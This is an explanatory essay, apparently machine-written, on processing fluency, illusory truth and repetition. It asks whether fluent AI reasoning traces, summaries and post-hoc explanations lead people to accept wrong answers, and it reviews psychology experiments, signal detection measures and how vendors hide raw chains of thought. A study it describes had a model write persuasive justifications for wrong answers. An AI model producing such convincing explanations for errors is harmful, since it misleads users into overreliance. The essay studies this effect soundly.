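# Processing fluency and the illusion of sound reasoning in AI explanations

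## AI explanations, reliance and the argument to be tested

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read, recall or think about something. Psychologists have found that people tend to take this ease as a sign that a statement is true, and that a smooth explanation can leave them believing they understand more than they do. Both tendencies matter for language models, the AI systems that generate text, because they now routinely give step-by-step reasoning with their answers, and that reasoning can read just as well when the answer is wrong. Researchers have begun to test whether showing people such reasoning makes them accept more wrong answers. If it does, a further question is whether fluency is the cause.

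### A wrong answer with good working

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The options include π²/4 − 2, which is right, and π²/4 + 2, which is wrong. The model in the study, DeepSeek R1, chose the right one. A single slip of sign leads to the other, and a solution containing the slip would run like this:

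1. Call the integral I. Replacing x with −x leaves x² cos x unchanged and turns 1/(1 + eˣ) into eˣ/(1 + eˣ). The two fractions add up to 1, so adding the two versions of the integral removes the denominator. It follows that I equals the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2.
2. Integration by parts gives I = π²/4 − 2K, where K is the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2.
3. A second integration by parts gives K = [−x cos x − sin x], taken between 0 and π/2, which is −1.
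4. Therefore I = π²/4 + 2.

The error is in step 3, where the sign before sin x should be a plus and K should be 1. Everything else is correct, including the clever symmetry trick in step 1. Someone who remembers a little calculus can catch the error without redoing the working, because x sin x is positive between 0 and π/2, so its integral there cannot be negative.

Someone who does not know this has much less to go on. They can check whether each line seems to follow from the one before, whether the notation looks right, and whether the result matches one of the options, but the faulty solution passes these tests as easily as the correct one. Palod and colleagues sought readers in roughly this position, so they recruited high school graduates, who know enough to engage with an explanation but mostly not enough to solve problems at this level. They reasoned that people who can solve the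 problems themselves do not need the explanation, so their judgments reveal little about its effect.

### What users see

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. Users see raw traces mainly through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's guide for software developers, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought and the answer in separate fields. Raw traces can be untidy. R1's trace for the integral contains a derivation of the symmetry rule, a question about whether the rule is always valid, a second derivation, and more checking after the answer.

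The main commercial systems give users a reasoning summary instead, or nothing. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace from developers who build on their models:

- Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature of its Claude models, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the default is to return no reasoning text at all, and a developer has to ask for the summary.
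- OpenAI likewise keeps the raw reasoning hidden and supplies a summary only on request.
- Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a default of returning only the final output, with optional summaries and an encrypted record of the internal reasoning.

This is a change from early 2025 practice, at least at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026). The defaults above apply to developers, and the maker of each app decides what its users see. ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that the user can open or ignore (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, *Explaining Too Much?*, 2026).

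Summaries tend to be chatty and easy to read. In a sample that Google publishes for app developers, the summary for a quadratic equation includes the remark "My gut tells me to try factoring". OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France is four sentences long, though the answer takes one. Summaries also leave out steps. When Palod and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, summarize R1's trace for the integral, the summary kept the symmetry trick but replaced most of the integration by parts with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". The sign slip would be in the omitted part, so a reader of such a summary would see the wrong result but not the step that caused it.

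A post-hoc explanation is a justification generated after the answer it supports. Palod and colleagues had a second model, DeepSeek V3, write these for R1's answers. They instructed V3 to explain in at most 250 words why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A user who asks a chatbot to justify the answer it just gave is making much the same request.

The worked solution in an ordinary reply is also close to a post-hoc explanation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summarized thinking is a few terse lines of division, and the reply then presents the method again in full sentences under a heading. Because the reasoning is hidden by default, the explanation most people read is probably the one in the reply, which the model writes after its reasoning has reached an answer.

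### Reliance and self-reported trust

Reliance means acting on or accepting an AI's answer, and overreliance means accepting a wrong one. Both are behaviors, whereas most questionnaires measure trust as a self-reported attitude to the system, so people's reported trust may not match their reliance. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, build on older automation research, which describes a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behavior that can break at any link. They therefore asked people three separate questions about an AI's moral judgment: whether its reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar cases.

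Palod and colleagues also measured trust and reliance separately. Their participants judged whether each answer was correct, with 25 cents at stake on each judgment, and rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. Someone might give the system a low rating and still accept nearly every answer because they have nothing better to go on, or rate it highly and check every line. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence of overreliance.

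### Discrimination, accuracy and a worked example

Counting accepted wrong answers is not enough either, since a reader can bring overreliance to zero by rejecting everything. What one would like from an explanation is that it helps people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Discrimination is how well a person separates the two, whatever their general readiness to accept. A standard measure comes from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for studying how people pick out signals from noise:

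d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right answers the reader accepts, F is the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. If a reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, d' is zero. In the same theory, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 measures how ready the reader is to accept answers, and a negative value means the reader leans towards accepting them.

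Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The figures below, which are invented, compare a reader who sees only the answers with readers who also see one of two styles of explanation.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| H | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| F (overreliance) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
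| Correct judgments, of 100 | 56 | 60 | 76 |
| d' | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.37 |
| c | −0.13 | −0.68 | −0.16 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 36% | 37% | 20% |

Explanation A modestly raises the number of correct judgments, from 56 to 60, but it also raises overreliance from 50% to 70%. The change in d', from 0.25 to 0.32, is well within the noise of a hundred judgments. The clearer change is in c, because the reader now accepts both right and wrong answers more readily. Since most of this AI's answers are right, accepting more of them raises the score, and a reader who accepted all 100 without looking would also score 60.

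The gain depends entirely on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates stay the same but only 40 of the 100 answers are right, the number of correct judgments falls from 54 without an explanation to 50 with explanation A. With explanation B, the reader accepts as many right answers as with A and far fewer wrong ones. This is a real improvement in discrimination, with hardly any change in readiness to accept.

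The last row of the table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with overreliance, the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. Under explanation A, overreliance rises by 20 points, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises by only about one, because the reader also accepts more right answers. The two measures can even move in opposite directions, so the choice between them can determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm. If the reader with explanation A had accepted 54 of the right answers instead of 48, overreliance would still be 70%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong would have fallen to 34%, below the figure for no explanation. Palod and colleagues report both measures, calling overreliance "misjudgment" and the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust".

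Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If the reader with explanation A feels 80% sure of each judgment on average and gets 60 out of 100 right, that reader is overconfident by 20 points. Good calibration does not require much insight into particular cases. Someone who always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated overall but has no idea which judgments are wrong. Fernandes and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of people's self-evaluations from metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity concerns people's own answers or judgments, whereas d' as used here concerns the AI's answers.

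### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry about fluent AI reasoning can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. People use ease of processing as a sign of truth.
2. Smooth explanations make people overrate their understanding.
3. Model reasoning reads smoothly whether or not it is sound or faithful.
4. Readers do not correct for this.

Therefore, showing reasoning raises overreliance.

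Reasoning is sound if its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer.

Researchers who study AI explanations have proposed parts of this argument. Palod and colleagues speculate that users recognize familiar problem-solving language in a trace and infer that a model that appears to be reasoning must have reached a correct answer. Fernandes and colleagues cited processing fluency when they predicted, before collecting data, that the most verbose format would produce the most trust and confidence. That prediction conflates verbosity with fluency, since a long trace may be hard to read.

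The first two premises describe human tendencies that psychologists studied before language models existed. The two tendencies can lead to the same mistake in different ways. A reader may take step 3 of the integral as true because it is easy to read, or may feel that the method now makes sense and so see no reason to check.

Premise 3 turns these tendencies into a problem. If smooth reasoning reliably went with right answers, ease would be a useful cue, and showing the reasoning would have an effect like that of explanation B. If smoothness has little to do with correctness, readers who rely on it will accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as with explanation A. The premise seems more plausible for summaries and post-hoc explanations than for raw traces, which contain false starts and repeated checks. The fluency argument therefore makes the testable prediction that, other things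 equal, a clean summary should produce more overreliance than the untidy trace it came from.

Premise 4 is the most open to change, because a reader who knows that an AI is often wrong, or who has lost money by believing it, might learn to give less weight to how well its explanations read.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because an explanation's content can expose an error. A reader who sees that K has come out negative may reject an answer that they would have accepted without any working. For overreliance to rise overall, the effect of easy reading has to outweigh this help. The conclusion could also be true for reasons other than the premises. Readers may take length as a sign of effort and technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise, and a confident tone may discourage them from checking, all without the text being any easier to read. A study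 which finds that people accept more wrong answers when they see the reasoning would support the conclusion, but showing that fluency was responsible would take a different kind of experiment.

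## Processing fluency and why ease is taken for truth

The argument's first premise is that people use ease of processing as a sign of truth. Psychologists have tested this by making a statement easier or harder to process without changing its meaning. If people believe the easier version more, the difference cannot come from the meaning.

### Kinds of ease

Perceptual fluency is ease in seeing or hearing the words. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list among its sources the contrast between figure and background, readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent. Linguistic fluency comes from features of the wording, such as rhyme, regular spelling or a sentence that ends as the reader expects. Conceptual fluency is ease in grasping or picturing what the words mean. A photo can add to this ease, and Newman, Garry and Unkelbach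 (2015) describe how a photo that relates to a claim can make it seem truer without proving anything about it. Retrieval fluency is ease in bringing something to mind, as when the name of a capital city comes at once.

People seem to be poor at telling these sources apart. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that a person can sense how easy something was to process overall but cannot tell what caused that feeling of ease.

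Fluency is close to familiarity, but *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) distinguishes the two, treating familiarity as something that can result when a person interprets the feeling of ease. Whittlesea and Williams showed the difference in a 1998 experiment. They had people read real words, pronounceable nonwords such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later asked which items had appeared before. Real words were the easiest to read, yet people most often mistakenly "recognized" new items when these were pronounceable nonwords. People expect to read real words easily, but when a nonsense word reads easily, the ease needs explaining, and they apparently explained it by supposing that they had seen the word before.

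Fluency describes a reader's experience of a text, unlike clarity and coherence, which are properties of the text itself. A clear proof may be fluent for a mathematician and difficult for everyone else, and darker ink makes a sentence easier to read without making its meaning clearer. Coherence, or how well statements or ideas fit together, tends to produce fluency. Topolinski and colleagues found that people process three words more easily when the words share a hidden connection (as salt, deep and foam all suggest the sea), even if they do not notice it.

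Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* that people find an argument easier to follow when it is coherent and logically valid, and that such an argument may deserve more belief. A reader who gives some weight to how smoothly an argument reads is therefore responding partly to its quality. But a good typeface or a neat phrase can produce much the same feeling.

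### From ease to belief

The standard explanation of how ease turns into belief has four steps.

1. A person processes a statement, and it goes easily or with difficulty.
2. The person feels this as a single overall impression, usually without noticing where it came from.
3. Since the person is busy judging the statement, they take the feeling to be a reaction to the statement itself.
4. They interpret the feeling in light of the question at hand. If the question is whether the statement is true, ease suggests that it is.

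Jiang and colleagues emphasize the second and third steps, writing that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to the sources of those feelings. The fourth step explains why the same manipulation can affect quite different judgments. Schwarz (2018) points out that people are likely to find something both beautiful and true when it is easy to process, even if the ease has an incidental source.

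The third step fails when the source of the feeling is obvious, which psychologists call discounting. People often guess that a city they recognize is larger than one they don't, but Oppenheimer showed in 2003 that they stop doing so when they know they recognize the name for some other reason, as with Chernobyl. Stump, Rummel and Voss tested discounting in truth judgments by falsely telling some participants that images flashed between the statements, too briefly to see, might be affecting their feelings. This gave participants another explanation for a pleasant or easy feeling, and having seen a statement before raised their belief in it less. But people discount a feeling only when they suspect another cause, and readers who have no idea that typeface or phrasing could matter have no reason to look for one.

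### Color contrast and rhyme

Reber and Schwarz (1999) ran the classic test of perceptual ease, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Sixteen statements were about well-known cities. The other sixteen, half of them false, were about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out strongly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the less visible statements true about as often as chance predicts, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

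The color of a sentence about Osorno has no bearing on where Osorno is, so the result is hard to explain as a response to content. The effect is also small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of the spread of scores, and is distinct from the d' used for discrimination. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues estimate the effect of repeating a statement at 0.49.

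Rhyme appears to have a larger effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, took 30 obscure rhyming sayings from dictionaries of proverbs and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one word with a synonym. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Each of 60 undergraduates read ten sayings in the original form and twenty in an altered form, and rated from 1 to 9 how accurately each described human behavior. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 said no when asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, and many looked puzzled by the question.

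It is less certain that ease was responsible. The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and the rhyming originals (7.06) scored no better than the altered versions (6.83 and 7.11). Either rhyme produces a kind of ease that their ratings did not capture, or people were responding to something else, such as the pleasure of a well-turned phrase. In 1999, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh leaned towards pleasure as the explanation, which is why they named the effect after Keats's line that beauty is truth. Some of the altered versions, such as "A person without reason is a deer being hunted", are also clumsy, so they differ from the originals in more than rhyme.

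In a second study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same two psychologists did appeal to fluency, proposing that people mistake the ease of processing a rhyme for conviction that it is true. People again judged unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", more accurate than versions that did not rhyme, such as one ending in "unmasks". The psychologists also cautioned some participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, and the advantage of rhyme shrank. Discounting predicts this, but the warning would presumably also weaken the effect if people simply liked the phrasing.

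### Rival accounts of the feeling

Psychologists disagree about why ease leads to belief. On one view, fluency is a neutral signal whose meaning people learn. Unkelbach argued for this view in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007). He first gave people statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h." For some participants, the true statements were always easy to read and the false ones hard, and for others he reversed the pairing. Everyone then judged statements they were unsure about. People who had learned that easy meant false called the hard-to-read statements true more often. On this account, people ordinarily take ease for truth because the two have tended to go together in their experience, and brief contrary experience can change the habit, at least for the length of an experiment.

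Unkelbach also reported that the reversal carried over from one source of ease to another. People who had learned from color contrast that easy meant false went on to distrust statements they had seen before. But in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016), Silva and colleagues found that a reversal learned with color contrast did not extend to repetition, and that repetition was harder than color contrast to associate with falsehood. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that ease feels the same whatever its source.

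A rival view holds that ease feels good, and that people take the good feeling as a sign of truth. There is decent evidence that ease feels good. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) found in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* that people judged pictures prettier when the contrast was higher, and liked them more when they saw them for longer. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) recorded the facial muscles of 75 students as they judged new and repeated statements in *The face of illusory truth*. The muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown relaxed more for repeated statements. But people also tense this muscle when they think hard, so the relaxation may reflect less effort as well as more pleasure.

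Attempts to change the feeling directly have given mixed results. In the 2021 experiments, Stump and colleagues flashed faces for 17 milliseconds before each judgment. Sad faces weakened the effect of repetition when people had first seen the statements a week earlier, but not ten minutes earlier. Koch and Forgas found that readable print made statements seem truer to people in a neutral mood, but not to people in a bad one. A good mood should then have strengthened the effect, but if anything it seemed to weaken it. Unkelbach and colleagues varied whether the information itself was positive or negative. People believed positive information more, but repetition raised belief by a similar amount in both cases.

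Unkelbach and Rom have since developed a theory based on memory. The words of a statement call up things a person already knows, which they call references. When many of these references correspond and are coherently linked, the statement is easy to process and seems true. Ease is then mostly a by-product of how well a statement fits with memory, which would make it a better guide to truth than a passing good mood. The theory explains the effect of repetition well, since a first reading can set up the links that make the second reading easy. It doesn't obviously explain why a statement printed in blue should be more believable than one in yellow, so the color effect, if real, would be a significant problem for the theory.

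### When ease is good evidence

If people learned to trust ease because it usually served them well, trusting it might be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach defend this position using a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields true beliefs sufficiently often. They set the threshold at better than chance, meaning more than 50% correct.

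Bayes' rule gives the probability that a statement is true once one knows that it is fluent:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) / [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

Suppose half of the statements from some source are true, and 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones are fluent. Out of 100 true and 100 false statements, 80 true ones and 40 false ones are fluent, so a fluent statement is true with probability 80/120, or 0.67. Difficulty is informative too, because a statement that is hard to process is true with probability 20/80, or 0.25.

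Now suppose that a skilled editor revises everything, so that 80% of the false statements are fluent as well. The reader meets 80 fluent truths and 80 fluent falsehoods, and the probability that a fluent statement is true falls to 0.5, the same as before the reader considered fluency. Fluency no longer helps the reader distinguish true statements from false ones, but each sentence feels just as it did before, so the reader can't detect the change from the feeling alone. Premise 3 of the argument is, in effect, that language models are a source of this kind.

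Reber and Unkelbach's own calculation does not rely on true statements being more fluent. They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes it fluent whether or not it is true. The two fluency terms in Bayes' rule are then equal and cancel, which leaves

p(true | fluent) = p(true)

A fluent statement is more likely to be true than false as long as most of the statements a person has come across are true. For example, if 90% of statements are true and people call fluent statements true 60% of the time, the share of correct judgments is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is above one half. The 60% figure is based on an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, in which 71 students judged 58.7% of the statements they had seen before to be true.

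This defense is weaker than it looks. The person in the example accepts 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so d' is zero, and they beat chance only because most of the statements are true. Someone who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. The calculation justifies a general readiness to believe what one has heard before, but it does not show that ease helps anyone tell true statements from false ones. Ease can do that only if true statements are more fluent to begin with, as in the example with 80% and 40%. Reber and Unkelbach note that their case would be stronger if false statements were less fluent, but they know of no evidence that they are.

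One of their reviewers used a calculation to make the reverse point. If only 1 in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements and 1 in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent, then a fluent statement has about a 1/4 chance of being true. Fluency is extremely informative here, since it raises the probability some 250-fold, but a person who believed every fluent statement would still be wrong about three times out of four. How well trusting fluent statements serves someone depends both on how much more often true statements are fluent than false ones and on what proportion of statements are false.

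### Do truth and ease go together?

Reber and Unkelbach offer two main reasons to expect true statements to be more fluent in ordinary life. First, there is only one correct figure for the height of the Pyramid of Cheops but countless incorrect ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often. Second, true statements have to be consistent with one another, and coherent statements are easier to process. They also suggest that most statements people encounter are true, because speakers mostly say what they believe, and cite a comparison of Wikipedia with a professional cancer database in which both had error rates below 2%.

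The first reason holds only while errors are scattered. Once many people repeat the same wrong figure, it gains the advantage that true statements were supposed to have, and Reber and Unkelbach make an exception for established falsehoods. They also describe a case in which exposure misleads. Stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths as homicide when Lichtenstein and colleagues studied them in 1978, but news outlets covered homicide much more heavily, so people encountered far more examples of homicide.

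Coherence has a similar weakness as a sign of truth. A referee's report on *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes fluency as a valid correlate of all the major criteria people use for truth, including coherence and compatibility with what they know. This may well be right about the criteria, but a false statement that fits a reader's other false beliefs also meets them, and will also be easy to process.

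Direct evidence is scarce, but the facial-muscle study provides a little. Stump and colleagues tested whether people judged factually true statements faster than false ones, since speed is a common indicator of fluency. They found no difference for either new or repeated statements. However, they had deliberately chosen statements that most people would be unsure about, such as "An ostrich's eyes are bigger than its brain" (which is true). Everyday statements might well show a correlation, but much of it would probably come from facts people already know, for which they have less need of a cue.

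### Which findings have held up

The effect of repetition on belief is one of the best-established findings in cognitive psychology, but the effect of color contrast now looks doubtful. A 2008 study by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that contrast mattered most when an easy-to-read statement followed a run of harder ones. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments based on that study, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. They found no effect on judged truth from either contrast or a surprising switch in contrast, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that the manipulation had worked. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

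A true effect of d = 0.13 would be easy to miss. Jiang and colleagues calculated that 54 participants are enough for a 95% chance of detecting the effect of repetition, at d = 0.49. By the same calculation, detecting an effect of d = 0.13 would require about 770. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence on its own, and so is a successful study with 229 participants. The combined analysis deserves more weight than either, and it suggests that the effect is small if it exists.

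Perceptual ease may still matter as much as other kinds. The referee quoted above notes that a fair comparison would require contrast and repetition to produce equally strong feelings of ease, and that researchers have not calibrated them to do so. Repeating a sentence may make it much easier to process than changing its color does.

The evidence for rhyme is stronger, because the effect appeared in both of McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's studies. The news site PsyPost reports that people also judged phrases with a mirrored pattern, such as "all for one, one for all", more accurate than paraphrases without it. These results support the view that a sentence's form can affect whether people believe it. They are weaker evidence that ease is the reason, because the students in the 1999 study found the non-rhyming versions just as easy to understand.

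### The dispute over hard-to-read fonts

The related claim that difficulty might make people stop and think has had a much worse record. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. Students who read the problems in a normal font solved 1.90 of the three on average, while those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues suggested that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

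In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 3,657 people who saw the normal font solved 1.43 problems on average, and the 3,710 who saw the difficult font solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

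Meyer and colleagues also found that that benefit came entirely from the widget problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The original control group had evidently done unusually badly by chance. If it had done as well as other Princeton students, the result would have been far from significant (p = 0.36).

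After early attempts to replicate the effect failed, Alter and colleagues proposed that a hard-to-read font helps only people of high ability, who can make use of the extra thought. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this. Yale students solved an average of 2.16 of the three problems in the normal font and 2.09 in the difficult one. Among 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once given a hint, the average scores before the hint were 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the difficult one.

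The difficult font slowed people down a little, from about 50 seconds to 53. They may have spent the extra time reading, and other evidence suggests that they were not thinking harder. If the font had made the problems seem more difficult, people should have been less confident in their answers, but Thompson and colleagues found that they were not. In another experiment, the font did not change the size of people's pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort.

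Results for other kinds of reasoning are similar. Alter and colleagues also reported that difficult fonts helped people judge whether syllogisms were valid. Meyer and colleagues counted one later successful replication and four failures. Collins (2025) notes in *The study that just won't die* that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also failed to reproduce the result. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) found no benefit at any level of numerical skill in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*.

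Memory seemed at first to be an exception. Meyer and colleagues thought the balance of evidence favored a memory benefit, perhaps because people remember words better when they read them slowly. But Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, reported null results. They pointed out that the fonts in the original memory experiments were unusual as well as hard to read, and may have helped by standing out. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* also reports no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a typeface made hard to read to help people remember.

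None of this refutes the idea that easy statements seem truer, but it does undermine the separate idea that people check a text more carefully when they find it hard to read. The second idea still appears in practical advice. Collins found it in a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommended harder-to-read fonts for AI transcription tools, to help users catch errors. He traced the claim to the 2007 paper, which had 1,442 citations by November 2025, compared with 349 and 139 for two papers that reported failures to replicate it.

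## Illusory truth: what repetition does to belief

The illusory truth effect means that people tend to judge a statement truer because they have encountered it before. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and it raises belief far more reliably than a clear typeface or a strong color does. The effect may matter for AI explanations because reasoning traces restate their premises and interim results, sometimes many times.

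### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment, in which people rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. People rated the repeated statements truer each time, and the increase was about the same for true and false statements.

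Most later experiments follow a simpler plan:

1. **Exposure.** People read a set of statements, usually while doing something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is.
2. **Delay.** This can last anywhere from no time at all to several months.
3. **Test.** People rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements.

The effect is the difference between the average ratings of old and new statements. Experimenters usually pick statements that people are unsure about and vary which ones are old from participant to participant, so that the old set is not more plausible to begin with. Seeing a statement in such a list is no evidence that it is true, especially when the experimenters tell participants that some of the statements are false.

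### The size of the effect

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues combined 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with null results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% CI 0.30 to 0.44).

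Hedges' g is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, so a g of 0.37 means that repetition raises ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, people's average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 6. The effect would be about a quarter of a point on that scale.

In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), people rated new statements about 4.1 on average and repeated ones about 4.5, on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Repetition moved them from being undecided to leaning slightly towards "true". That shift is too small to turn disbelief into conviction, but it can change people's answer when they have to choose between true and false. In one experiment in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), students who had first rated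 statements for interest called 62% of repeated falsehoods true, compared with 50% of new ones.

Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of repetition on belief in true statements (0.46) and in false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore seems to make people more willing to accept statements in general, without making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

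The effect also varies a great deal. The meta-analysis implies that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so if they are roughly normally distributed, about one in five is below zero. The circumstances of the first reading account for some of this variation:

| | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First task: judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| First task: something unrelated | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
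| First task: only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Same wording at test | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |

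The cues include unreliable sources, feedback after reading, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that". When a cue indicated that a statement was false, people on average believed it less than a new statement. The difference between repeating a statement word for word and rewording it was not significant, and only 16 effect sizes involved rewording, but the effect does not depend on seeing the same words again. Seeing a statement for more than five seconds the first time was associated with a larger effect, though this result was less robust.

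In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements would be false made no significant difference to the illusory truth effect. According to Brashier and colleagues, however, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz found that such a warning cuts the effect in half. An experiment that varies only the warning is better evidence of what warnings do than a comparison of studies that differ in many other ways.

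### Number of repetitions and delay

Hassan and Barber tested how much further repetitions add. People rated how interesting they found facts such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and saw some of them far more often than others. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones from 1 to 6. In the second experiment, with 57 people, the averages were:

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
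|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first exposure raised ratings by 0.62 points, the next eight together by 0.52, and the last 18 by 0.09. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. If the same holds for a reasoning trace, the second mention of a claim increases belief in it the most, and the tenth adds very little.

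The effect also fades with time. Henderson and colleagues had people sort statements by topic, then tested the same people four times, using different statements each time. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately afterwards, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Comparisons across studies, including the 2026 meta-analysis, had not shown such a steady decline. Henderson and colleagues' result deserves more weight on how the effect changes over time, because they followed the same 567 people, apart from some dropouts, and used the same procedure throughout.

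The large immediate effect counts against the idea that people discount ease when they know its source. Repetition affected people most right after the first reading, when they should find it easiest to notice. Someone reading an AI's reasoning usually sees a claim restated within a few minutes, so the immediate effect is the relevant one.

### What knowledge protects against

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted facts people could be expected to know, such as the fact that the Pacific is the largest ocean. The finding challenged psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition has this effect only when people don't know the answer.

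To explain this, they compared two models of how people judge a statement. In both, K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the probability that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and G is the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability of calling a false statement true is

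(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

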